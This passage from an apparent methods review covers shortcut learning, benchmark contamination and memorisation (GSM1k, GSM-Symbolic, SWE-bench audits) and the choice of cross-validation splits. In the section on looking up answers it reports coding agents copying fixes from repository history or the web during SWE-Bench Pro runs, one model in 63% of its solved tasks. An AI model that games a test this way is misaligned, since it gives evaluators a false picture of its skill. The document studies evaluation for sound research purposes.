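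*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses a similar pair for reasoning models, asking each question with and without a hint at the answer. It counts the reasoning as a shortcut if the model is right with the hint and wrong without it. Random variation can inflate this count. Suppose a model ignores hints and has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt. About 40% of its correct answers with a hint would then count as shortcuts, because the attempt without the hint happened to fail. Asking each question twice without the hint would show how much of the count is due to chance.

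Some researchers instead look for the shortcut in the model's explanation. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) studies models that judge whether an image is persuasive, where the shortcut is to treat relevance to the message as persuasiveness. It defines a *shortcut rate* as the share of a model's positive answers whose explanations show this shortcut. For a version of the LLaVA model, the rate was 13.9% among all positive answers and 16.3% among the wrong ones. Since the two rates are close, the shortcut can't explain most of the wrong answers. The measure also misses any shortcut that the model uses but doesn't mention.

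### Shuffling known cues or introducing new ones

Holding out a whole scenario often removes the old cue and introduces unfamiliar material at the same time. *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, separates these effects using handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. In training, each digit has its own set of backgrounds, so a network can identify the digit from the background alone. One test shuffles the training backgrounds among the digits, so the backgrounds are familiar but misleading. The other uses backgrounds the network has never seen.

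With four backgrounds per digit, eight small networks with averaged predictions scored 42.1% on shuffled backgrounds and 67.6% on new ones. If unfamiliar pictures were the main problem, the new backgrounds should have been harder. They were easier, which points to a shortcut. Testing only on new backgrounds would have underestimated the shortcut's effect by 25.5 points.

Hidayat also measured how often the prediction matched the digit that the background had accompanied before shuffling. With eight backgrounds per digit, this rate was 26.9% for a single network and 16.3% for the group of eight, while accuracy on shuffled backgrounds rose from 71.3% to 88.4%. The group's accuracy and match rate add up to more than 100%, so some shuffled backgrounds must still have matched their digit. If the shuffle was random, about a tenth of them did, and even a network that ignored the background would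 have a match rate of about 10%. The group therefore probably depends less on the background than the 16.3% suggests.

With only one or two backgrounds per digit, the networks followed the background almost every time, but with 32, one small network was right more than 90% of the time. With eight backgrounds, two larger networks still relied more on the shortcut, scoring 13.0% and 26.6% compared with 71.3% for the small one, though Hidayat warns that this may depend on the training settings. A similar test for the scam filter would swap links, sums of money and greetings between known scams and genuine messages, while keeping the facts that make each message a scam or not.

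### Was the evidence learnable?

None of these tests can show by itself that the model could have learned to use the evidence. To check that, a tester can train a similar model on the same examples with the cue hidden. Hidayat trained the small network on the digits without their backgrounds, and it scored about 94%, so the failures with backgrounds weren't due to unreadable digits.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, made a similar comparison with two models that evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One reads all the working so far, while the other sees only the part of the expression it is currently solving. Both had the same architecture and were trained on the same expressions. On problems no longer than those in training, both were right at least 99.6% of the time. When the working was 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as the training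 limit, the model that read everything scored 24.5% and the restricted one scored 99.3%. A model could therefore learn to solve the longer problems from the training data.

Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that gives the right answer on every training example and takes fewer bits to describe than the intended rule. They prove that if a model's rule is shorter than any rule that uses only the relevant part of the input, the model must fail on some part it has already solved in training once the surrounding text changes. This suggests testing the model on a familiar part on its own. Results on long problems are less conclusive, because the length of the text is also new to the model that reads everything. The restricted model also does worse on the longest problems, scoring 76.4%, but some of the parts it sees there are longer than any in training.

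### What each test predicts

The table shows the result to expect from each test if only one explanation applies, although in real models more than one often does. A model that never had a chance to learn the evidence usually matches the shortcut column in the first row and the harder-scenario column in the others.

| Test | Shortcut | Harder scenario | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and test within the new scenario | High within it, low when held out | Low in both cases | High in both cases |
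| Partial-input baseline | Well above guessing and close to the full model | Near guessing, with the full model also low | Full model far above the baseline |
| Remove or equalise the cue | Score falls, unless other cues replace it | Score stays low | Score stays high |
| Set the cue against the evidence | Model gives the answer that the cue suggests | Errors don't favour the cue's answer | Model gives the answer that the evidence supports |
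| Shuffle known cues or introduce new ones | Worse with shuffled cues than with new ones | About equally low with both | High with both |
| Contrast sets | Same answer to both versions | Errors on either version | Both versions right |

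## How can memorised test items be told from skill?

The holdouts described so far require control of the training data. Suppose the scam-filter team drops its own classifier and asks a general-purpose language model whether each message is a scam. The model's developer has not disclosed most of the training text, which probably includes news reports, police warnings and forum posts about the parcel-fee scam, and the team has no way to remove them. If the team's test messages were ever online, it also can't find out whether the model trained on them. A score of 95% could mean that the model recognises fraud or that it has seen these messages before.

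### Memorisation as a measured quantity

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure memorisation by asking what would have happened without the item. Let *A* be a training procedure, *S* a training set, and *i* an item in it with input $x_i$ and correct answer $y_i$. Then

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

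where *h* is the trained model and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without item *i*. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights, so each term is a share of training runs.

Say the team trains its old classifier 100 times with a parcel message in the training set and 100 times without it. If the classifier gets that message right in 95 of the first runs and 60 of the second, the memorisation is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. For a more typical message the counts might be 97 and 96, which gives 0.01. Training on the second message made little difference because the classifier usually got it right anyway. Contamination therefore doesn't prove that a score is inflated. If a share *c* of a benchmark leaked into training, and the leaked items have an average memorisation of $\bar m$, the score is too high by roughly $c\,\bar m$. With 30% leaked and an average of 0.35, that is about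 10.5 percentage points.

The definition can understate memorisation when a text has many copies. If the same message appears on fifty websites, deleting one copy from the training data changes almost nothing, so the measured memorisation is close to zero even if the model can reproduce the message word for word. To avoid this, a tester has to remove every copy at once.

The direct calculation takes a lot of computation even for small networks. Feldman and Zhang estimate that measuring each value to within 0.1 would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. They instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, then compared the networks trained on a given example with those trained without it. For ImageNet they used 2,000 networks. About 32% of its training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3, and removing those images lowered test accuracy by about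 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of random images. Many of the memorised images were unusual examples of their class, and memorising one can help a network recognise another like it, so memorisation isn't always a fault in the model, even though it is a problem for a test score.

The first term of the formula is easy to observe because it is the model's score. The second is missing because nobody outside the company can retrain a frontier model without a given benchmark, and the company could hardly afford to do it item by item. The practical tests all estimate the second term from other items that the model is less likely to have seen, so each test depends on whether those items are as hard as the benchmark's own.

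### Near copies, new questions and altered questions

These methods took shape on models that are now obsolete, and the scores from 2024 and earlier are history.

A tester with access to the training data can separately score the test items that have near copies in it. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) did this for three randomly split sets of factual questions. None contained exact duplicates, but 28% to 34% of the test questions had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set, usually differing by a word or two. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on one set, Natural Questions.

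| System | All questions | Near copy in training | Only the answer in training | Neither in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID (searches Wikipedia) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B (answers from its weights) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART (answers from its weights) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The last system just finds the training question most like the new one and repeats its answer. It did as well as BART overall, which suggests that BART had learned little more than the training answers. T5-11B beat FID on the near copies but scored far lower on everything else. Part of each drop may be because the questions in the last column are harder, since Lewis and colleagues expected fewer of them to have common answers such as countries.

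Similar comparisons exist for code. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites 2024 work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the programming problems most and least similar to a model's training data. Simple problems are also the most likely to have copies online, so differences in difficulty probably explain part of these gaps too.

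Another approach is to write new questions that match the old ones. GSM8K is a public set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 similar problems from people who used no language model, and called the new set GSM1k. They checked that the two sets were equally hard. When people tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

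The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. For a model scoring around 80%, the margin of sampling error on this difference is about ±3 points, so the larger drops were real but the smallest could be due to chance. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops, as we would expect if they had memorised some of it. But even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues suspected that strong models had also seen GSM8K but could solve its problems regardless, which would make those problems like the typical parcel message, with a memorisation of 0.01.

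Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original wording was on the high side of the range of scores on the altered versions. Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. They took these results as a hint of contamination and, more boldly, as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

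*GSM-Symbolic* became a standard citation for that view, but a re-analysis has considerably weakened its evidence. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) retested 20 models, allowing for differences in difficulty between problems. The drop in scores on altered problems was statistically significant for only eight. The altered problems also tended to contain larger whole numbers, which partly or fully explained the drop for several of those eight. Only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns learned in training. Zhang and colleagues had guarded against the same effect of number size by discarding new problems until the sizes of the answers matched.

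Changing a rule is a stricter test than changing a number, because the memorised answer becomes wrong. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) uses puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and changes one statement or part of one. For example, if Ann says of herself and Bob "we are both knaves", she must be a knave and Bob a knight. If the statement is changed to "at least one of us is a knave", she must be a knight and Bob a knave, so a model that repeats the original answer gets both people wrong.

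*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) ran a similar test, slightly changing the conditions of well-known Chinese school problems. In some cases leading models lost more than half of their performance, and neither extra instructions nor worked examples restored it. The models seem to have memorised types of problem more than individual items. A model may also treat an odd condition as a misprint and answer the question the user probably meant, which is sometimes what the user wants.

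The last substitute is to compare scores on problems that first appeared before and after the model's training data ended, since the model can't have memorised the later ones. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, records when each problem appeared for this purpose. The old and new problems must still be equally difficult, and nobody can adjust their difficulty in advance the way Zhang and colleagues did.

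### Remembered fixes in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from an issue, usually a bug report, that developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and must write a patch (a change to the code) that passes tests the model can't see. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked, and from August 2024 AI companies quoted it more often than any other coding score.

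OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended abandoning the benchmark, partly because models remembered the answers. To show this, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's number, description, original fix and tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to get GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview to reveal details that it had not given them. GPT-5 could vary the instructions, the question and the opening words of the other model's answer. A judge model rated each reply, and a second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

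Some of the three published examples are more convincing than others. Given only the number of a task from Django, a web framework, Gemini produced the issue and the fix, including the exact new pattern for checking usernames. It is unlikely to have guessed these. GPT-5.2 was given a hint that the code shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right method and reproduced the added check, which covers a missing username or a missing password. The hint explains the username part of the check but not the password part.

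Opus quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. Those lines were in the old code, and the fix consisted of deleting them. The example shows that Opus remembered Astropy, but an agent attempting the task would see the same lines anyway.

OpenAI published examples without saying how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did count them in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Human experts revealed each issue piece by piece to a model that had no access to the code, and looked for details that nobody had told it. Every model tested showed clear evidence of a leak on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure probably overstates memorisation, because naming an affected file counts as evidence, and a model that knows Django well could often do that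 for an issue it had never seen. Recall of the patch or the tests, which the 18% figure measures, is harder to explain without memorisation.

A model can recall a fix and still fail the task. *BenchChecker* (2026) describes a model that failed a task needing only a one-line repair because it blamed the wrong function and so applied whatever it remembered of the patch in the wrong place. To estimate how many points a score would lose without recall, a tester still needs comparison items.

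### Naming the faulty file

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) used tasks from elsewhere for that comparison. In a partial-input test like those used to find cues, they gave ten models a project's name and the text of an issue, but none of the code, and asked which file needed changing. The best model, OpenAI's o3, named a correct file for 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

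That figure alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because some issues mention the file, and a model may have legitimately learned how a famous project is organised. Liang and colleagues therefore collected issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch, and newer issues from the benchmark's own projects. The table shows scores averaged across all ten models.

| Issues | Projects | Correct file, all issues | Correct file, issues without paths or imports |
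|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | The benchmark's 12 | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | The benchmark's 12 | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues | The benchmark's 12 | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Outside issues | Seven others | 50.4% | 37.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives a best score of 53% on outside projects, but its chart shows 56%.)

Comparing the first and last rows amounts to a source-level holdout, with the project as the source. Unusually, the outside projects are almost certainly in the models' training data too, and Liang and colleagues chose them for that reason. If the training data covers NumPy about as well as Django, general familiarity can't explain a 17-point advantage on the benchmark's projects, and exposure to the benchmark itself becomes the more likely cause.

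Liang and colleagues conclude that the models remember particular tasks and are also biased towards the benchmark's projects. Their figures support the first claim better than the second. Almost the whole drop appears on newer issues from the same projects, and there is no further drop on issues from other projects. However, with about 200 issues in each of the last two rows, the difference between them has a margin of error of up to 9 points, so a modest bias towards the benchmark's projects could go undetected.

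Several ordinary differences between the sets could also produce the drop. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) reports that over half of SWE-bench's tasks come from two of its 12 projects, so a model that knows which files in those two change most often can guess well. It also finds that the fixes in SWE-bench are much simpler than those in two newer benchmarks, and simple faults may be easier to locate. SWE-bench Verified leaves out unclear issues, which might account for the 3.5-point difference between the first two rows. Newer issues may also concern files that developers added or moved after the model's training, in which case the model's knowledge of the project is merely out of date.

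A better comparison would use old issues that never entered SWE-bench, drawn from the same 12 projects. If models locate the relevant code for those issues as well as they do for the benchmark's, their advantage comes from knowing the projects as they were at the time. If they do worse, it comes from having seen the benchmark.

Liang and colleagues' second test is less open to these objections, because knowing where files are kept doesn't help a model reproduce their exact wording. The researchers deleted the functions that the fix had changed and asked models to write them again, given the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of five-token runs matched the real code. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18.2% on newer issues and 13.9% on outside projects.

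In a third test, models saw only the code just before each change. In 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks, depending on the model, they completed at least one changed passage exactly. Some of those passages are probably short enough to guess, but Liang and colleagues have no matching figure for newer issues to show how many.

### Changing the names in the code

Chen and colleagues also measured how far scores fall when the code looks unfamiliar. They reworded the issue, replaced the project's own names (Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reordered the functions within files, and rewrote the code around the fault without changing its behaviour. For the last two, they ran the project's tests to check that the fault was still there and that everything else worked. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

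| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names replaced | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | – | – | 42.3 |

Gemini's loss is the largest, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak, so its figures shouldn't be ranked with the others.

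Rewording the issue made almost no difference, so the models weren't relying on its exact text. Most of the loss came from changing the names. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and submitted the same patch both times. For the two models Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, over 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the code rather than editing or testing.

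To check whether the new names simply make the code harder to follow, Chen and colleagues applied all four changes to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes, and they conclude that the changes don't make a task harder. This control is weak because it could easily miss a loss as large as the one on SWE-bench Verified, where the model lost about a quarter of its successes. A quarter of 19 is fewer than five tasks, or about 4 points, and the margin of error with only 110 tasks is about ±7 points. The number of actions the model took is more informative. It rose by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks, so the original names helped more on the benchmark.

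The experiment shows that part of the score depends on familiarity with well-known projects, which is broader than remembering the 500 fixes. That familiarity would help a company that wants an agent to maintain Django, but not a company with private code, for which the right-hand column is the better guide.

### Looking up the answer during the test

A model can also pass a task without remembering or solving it, if it can find the fix while it works. Software projects keep a history of every change, and some test environments gave the agent access to later changes or to the web. This happened on SWE-Bench Pro, the newer, harder benchmark OpenAI had recommended in February. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, removed the benchmark from its coding index in June 2026 because some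 models had copied solutions from a project's history.

Copying and memory both raise the score, but a tester can tell them apart. Copying shows up in the record of the agent's actions and stops when the tester blocks access to the answer, whereas memory is in the model's weights, so blocking access doesn't remove it. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, describes an audit in which Cursor, a code editor company, both checked the record and blocked access. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting retrieved the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. After Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

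The 63% of solutions that were copied account for 54.9 of the 87.1 points, but the score fell by only 14.1 points when Opus could no longer look up the answers. If the tasks it had solved without retrieval stayed solved, it also solved about 74% of the others. An agent that finds a shortcut will take it even when it doesn't need to, so the share of copied solutions greatly overstates the loss of skill. The 73.0% may still include fixes that the model remembers, because closing the history doesn't stop it from recalling them.

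### Tests that reject correct answers

Faulty tests distort scores differently from memory or copying, and the failures they cause are easy to mistake for a limit on the models' ability. OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

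That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. An equally skilled model that had also memorised the fixes for half of the faulty tasks would score 91.8%, and its whole lead would come from memorisation. As skilled models get closer to the ceiling, their ranking on a benchmark like this depends more on what they have memorised.

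The same faults can help detect memorisation. If a test requires a name that nobody could infer, passing it suggests that the model had memorised the answer. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. This information seems to have come from Django's release notes rather than the benchmark, but in either case it dates from after the issue, and a developer fixing a new fault wouldn't have it.

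The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in calling the benchmark contaminated, since contamination can make its rivals look better than they are. But OpenAI included its own model among the contaminated ones, and Chen and colleagues and Liang and colleagues independently found signs of memorisation.

In February, OpenAI questioned models about SWE-Bench Pro, its proposed replacement, and found fewer and milder leaks. No model could reproduce a complete fix. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation because about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that classified 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable.

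Some of these faults raise scores. In 9.4% of the benchmark, the problem the engineers named most often was tests that check too little, which can let an incomplete fix pass. If the other faulty tasks, 24.7% of the benchmark, all rejected correct work, an agent that followed its instructions perfectly would score about 75%. This ceiling is rough, because the reviewers' categories overlap and a broken task isn't always impossible. Still, the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and scores above the ceiling suggest that models pass some tasks by guessing an unstated requirement, remembering it or looking it up.

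Companies have begun to mention memorisation when they release models. Ganhotra cites a note on evidence of memorisation beside GPT-5.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro, and a similar note for Claude Opus 4.7. He argues that every published score should come with the results of such audits and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. Outsiders can't calculate that second score from OpenAI's two audits, because the company published its findings without saying which tasks were broken.

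## When does a scenario-level holdout mislead?

A team that trains its own filter can keep a whole scheme out of the training data, but the held-out score can still be wrong. It is too high if the held-out scheme shares a cue with the training schemes, and too low if the test messages are less like the training data than the messages the filter will process in use.

### New data with the old cue

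Model B, which relies on a cue, still came out ahead when most of the held-out schemes contained that cue. In such a test, the held-out gap can even disappear. Suppose a filter classifies 98% of messages correctly when the cue points to the right answer, but only 20% when it points to the wrong one. If the cue is right in 95% of messages in both the known schemes and the held-out one, the filter scores 94.1% on each. The gap is zero, although the filter misclassifies four out of five messages when the cue is wrong.

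In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested how well outside datasets expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. They studied ten question-answering models that pick the answer out of a given passage, all trained on the SQuAD dataset. Five were among the thirty most downloaded models of this kind on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

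The researchers ranked the models by their scores on five other datasets and, separately, by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question, an answer of a typical length, or the first person named when the question begins with "who". To measure reliance, they divided SQuAD's test questions into those that a shortcut could solve and those it couldn't, and calculated the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second.

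They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. If *C* pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings and *D* pairs are in opposite orders, then, ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

A τ of 0.70 means the rankings agree on 85% of pairs, and a τ of 0.09 means they agree on about 55%, little better than chance. In a further experiment, shown in the right-hand column of the table, the researchers trained one model, RoBERTa-Large, on each dataset in turn and measured its average reliance on the same shortcuts.

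| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Average drop for a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD (in distribution) | 0.70 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22% |

(The paper also gives slightly higher agreement for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, at 0.87 and 0.78.)

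A developer would have learned less about shortcuts by testing on SearchQA or NaturalQuestions than by testing on SQuAD's own test questions. The model that scored best on NaturalQuestions lost 4.65% on average when the shortcuts failed, while the model that relied on them least lost 3.61%.

With only ten models, a τ of up to about 0.5 could arise by chance, so the differences among the top four datasets are not meaningful. SQuAD also has an advantage because its score and the measure of reliance come from the same questions. The low agreement for SearchQA and NaturalQuestions is harder to dismiss.

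Answer length is the most worrying case. All ten models lost the most accuracy, between 10% and 17%, when this shortcut failed, yet no dataset's ranking had an agreement above 0.29 with the ranking for this shortcut. Part of the loss may be ordinary difficulty, since the researchers counted only exact matches, which are harder to get with long answers.

Štefánik and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to shortcuts that the datasets share, and the right-hand column confirms the overlap. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on TriviaQA relied heavily on the shortcuts, yet TriviaQA was the best dataset for exposing them. The researchers found no reliable way to predict which datasets make good tests, but they noticed that the two worst have unusual formats, so a model may score better on them by coping with the format.

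A team can check for a shared cue by running a partial-input baseline, such as a classifier that is given only the links and sums of money, on the held-out scheme. If the baseline does as well on that scheme as on the old ones, the held-out scheme still contains the cue. If the team can identify the cue in each message, it should also report accuracy separately for messages where the cue points to the correct label and messages where it points to the wrong one.

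### When the language model already knows the scenario

Even if the team trains its own filter, the general-purpose language model the filter is built on was probably trained on text about the held-out scheme, so the scheme isn't entirely new to the model.

In research on probes, too, a dataset held out from the probe's training may have been in the language model's training data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained probes to predict whether a language model's answer was correct, and held out datasets such as TriviaQA from the probe's 1,800 training examples. But TriviaQA had been public for years when Meta trained Llama 3.1, one of the language models in the study, so that model may well have been trained on its questions.

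If the language model's pretraining data described a held-out scam, the holdout score can still be accurate for scams already described on the web, because the deployed filter will have had the same pretraining. But the score is too high as a forecast for schemes that scammers haven't invented yet. To find out how much pretraining contributes, the team can ask the language model to classify the held-out messages before training it on any scams. If it already does nearly as well as the finished filter, the holdout score is weak evidence of what the filter learned from the other schemes.

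Testing on schemes first reported after the language model's training data ended is a stricter check, provided the newer schemes aren't also harder. LiveCodeBench uses dated problems in the same way.

### Does splitting by patient make the test too hard?

A held-out score understates a filter's accuracy when most messages come from known schemes. If the filter scores 95% on known schemes and 70% on new ones, and one message in ten comes from a new scheme, it would classify 92.5% of messages correctly. By the same weighting, Model B was the better choice until new schemes reached a third of the traffic. The team can estimate the share of messages from new schemes by sorting a few hundred recent messages into known and new schemes.

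Saeb and colleagues recommended keeping all of a patient's records on the same side of the split. Medical researchers have argued about whether such a split is unfair even when the model will be used only on new patients. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains responses from two reviewers of the Saeb paper, Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, and a reply from the original researchers.

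Little argued that people differ so much that a split by person gives the training and test sets different distributions. In his example, speech recordings from Parkinson's disease research, every person's values for one feature differed significantly from those of everyone else combined. Successive recordings from the same person were almost uncorrelated, at 0.06 on average, so he saw no dependence between records that would require keeping one person's recordings in the same set.

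Little warned that leaving out a person can remove a pattern the model needs, so that it underfits and the measured error is too high. With few patients, the estimate also varies widely. A split by patient doesn't remove other cues, either. If all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, a model can diagnose the disease from signs of age and still pass the test. Little suggested splitting the data both by patient and by record, treating a large difference between the two scores as a sign that the model is recognising people, and then fixing that problem in the data.

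Varoquaux agreed that a holdout can measure a cue's effect but not remove it. However, he thought that the intended use should decide the split in clinical work, so a diagnostic tool for new patients must be tested on new patients. He described a different test for a cue that remains after splitting by patient. Older people move more in brain scanners, so a model could estimate age from blur. Researchers therefore tested their model on a subset of scans in which age and movement were uncorrelated.

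Saeb and colleagues replied in the same publication that a random split would let a small study "diagnose" Parkinson's from nose length, because nose length helps to identify the person. They accepted that holding out patients isn't sufficient, but maintained that it is far more meaningful than splitting by record.

Saeb and colleagues have the better argument about new patients. Little shows that a random split correctly estimates accuracy on more records from the same mixture of people, but a clinic's next patient isn't in that mixture. The clinic will face the same difference between training and test distributions that he objects to. He is right that a model trained on few people will do worse than one trained on many, so the held-out score underestimates how well the same system would do if trained on more people. One can check for this by gradually adding patients to the training set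 and seeing whether the held-out error is still falling.

Later work doesn't settle how much to trust each split. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* found that splitting by record significantly inflated performance. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs with three blood samples each, calls running both splits the best current practice, on the assumption that one overestimates performance and the other underestimates it. But both scores can be too high if new patients differ from everyone in the study, so true performance need not lie between them.

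### When the held-out region is too far away

The debate in ecology produced better evidence because researchers could calculate a model's true error. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, treated an existing map of forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin as the truth. They sampled 500 sites, trained a model on them to predict the rest of the map from 28 variables such as climate and soil, and compared the model's true error with the estimate from each kind of test. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the sites.

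Random splits estimated the map's accuracy almost correctly when the sampling sites were spread across the region, but overestimated it when the sites were clustered, because each test site had training sites nearby and most of the map did not. The two spatial holdouts underestimated accuracy under all three sampling designs. The harsher one tested each site after removing all training data within 350 kilometres of it.

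The region measures 928 by 1,642 kilometres, so with 500 randomly placed sites, a typical point on the map is roughly 28 kilometres from the nearest one. The spatial holdout therefore tested the model's predictions at more than ten times the distance that the map required. Wadoux and colleagues concluded that researchers should judge maps by checking a random sample of locations from the whole area instead of using spatial holdouts.

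Meyer and Pebesma (2022) replied in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables* that nobody is likely to collect such a sample worldwide. Existing field data are concentrated in Europe and North America, and are clustered even there. They argued that a test must involve predictions like those the model will make in use, which with clustered data requires controlling the distance between training and test sites.

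Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, repeated the Amazon simulation and added two cases, one with moderately uneven sampling and one in which the model had to predict an entirely new region. They recommend a method they helped develop, which chooses test sites so that their distances from the training data match those of the places where the model will be used. This method gave reliable estimates except in the new region, where every kind of split, including theirs and the spatial holdout, was too optimistic.

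Scam-filter developers can borrow the comparison of distances. For each recent message, they would measure the distance to the most similar training message, using some numerical measure of similarity between texts, and do the same for each held-out message. Let $F_{\text{use}}(d)$ and $F_{\text{test}}(d)$ be the shares of recent and held-out messages within distance *d* of the training data. The Wasserstein distance, which Linnenbrink and colleagues use to compare distributions of distances, is the area between the two curves:

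$$W = \int_0^\infty \lvert F_{\text{use}}(d) - F_{\text{test}}(d)\rvert \, \mathrm{d}d$$

If *W* is large, the test is probably too hard when the held-out messages are generally farther away and too easy when they are closer. But distance is only a proxy for difficulty. A genuine bank alert can have almost the same wording as a scam, so a very close message can still be hard to classify.

### A "new" class that was in the training data

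A badly constructed holdout can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a detector meant to flag unfamiliar kinds of documents. Its AUC was 0.326, which means it usually rated the "new" documents as more familiar than the ordinary ones. The new documents were memos, but the underlying model had trained on memos, and the examples used to define normal for the detector also included them. Rating them as familiar was therefore correct, but the test counted it as an error.

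After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUC on memos was 0.911. Removing three other document classes in the same way gave AUCs of 0.818 to 0.891. Leaving the test class in the training data lowered the score because the detector's task was to recognise what is new. In an ordinary classifier, it would raise the score.

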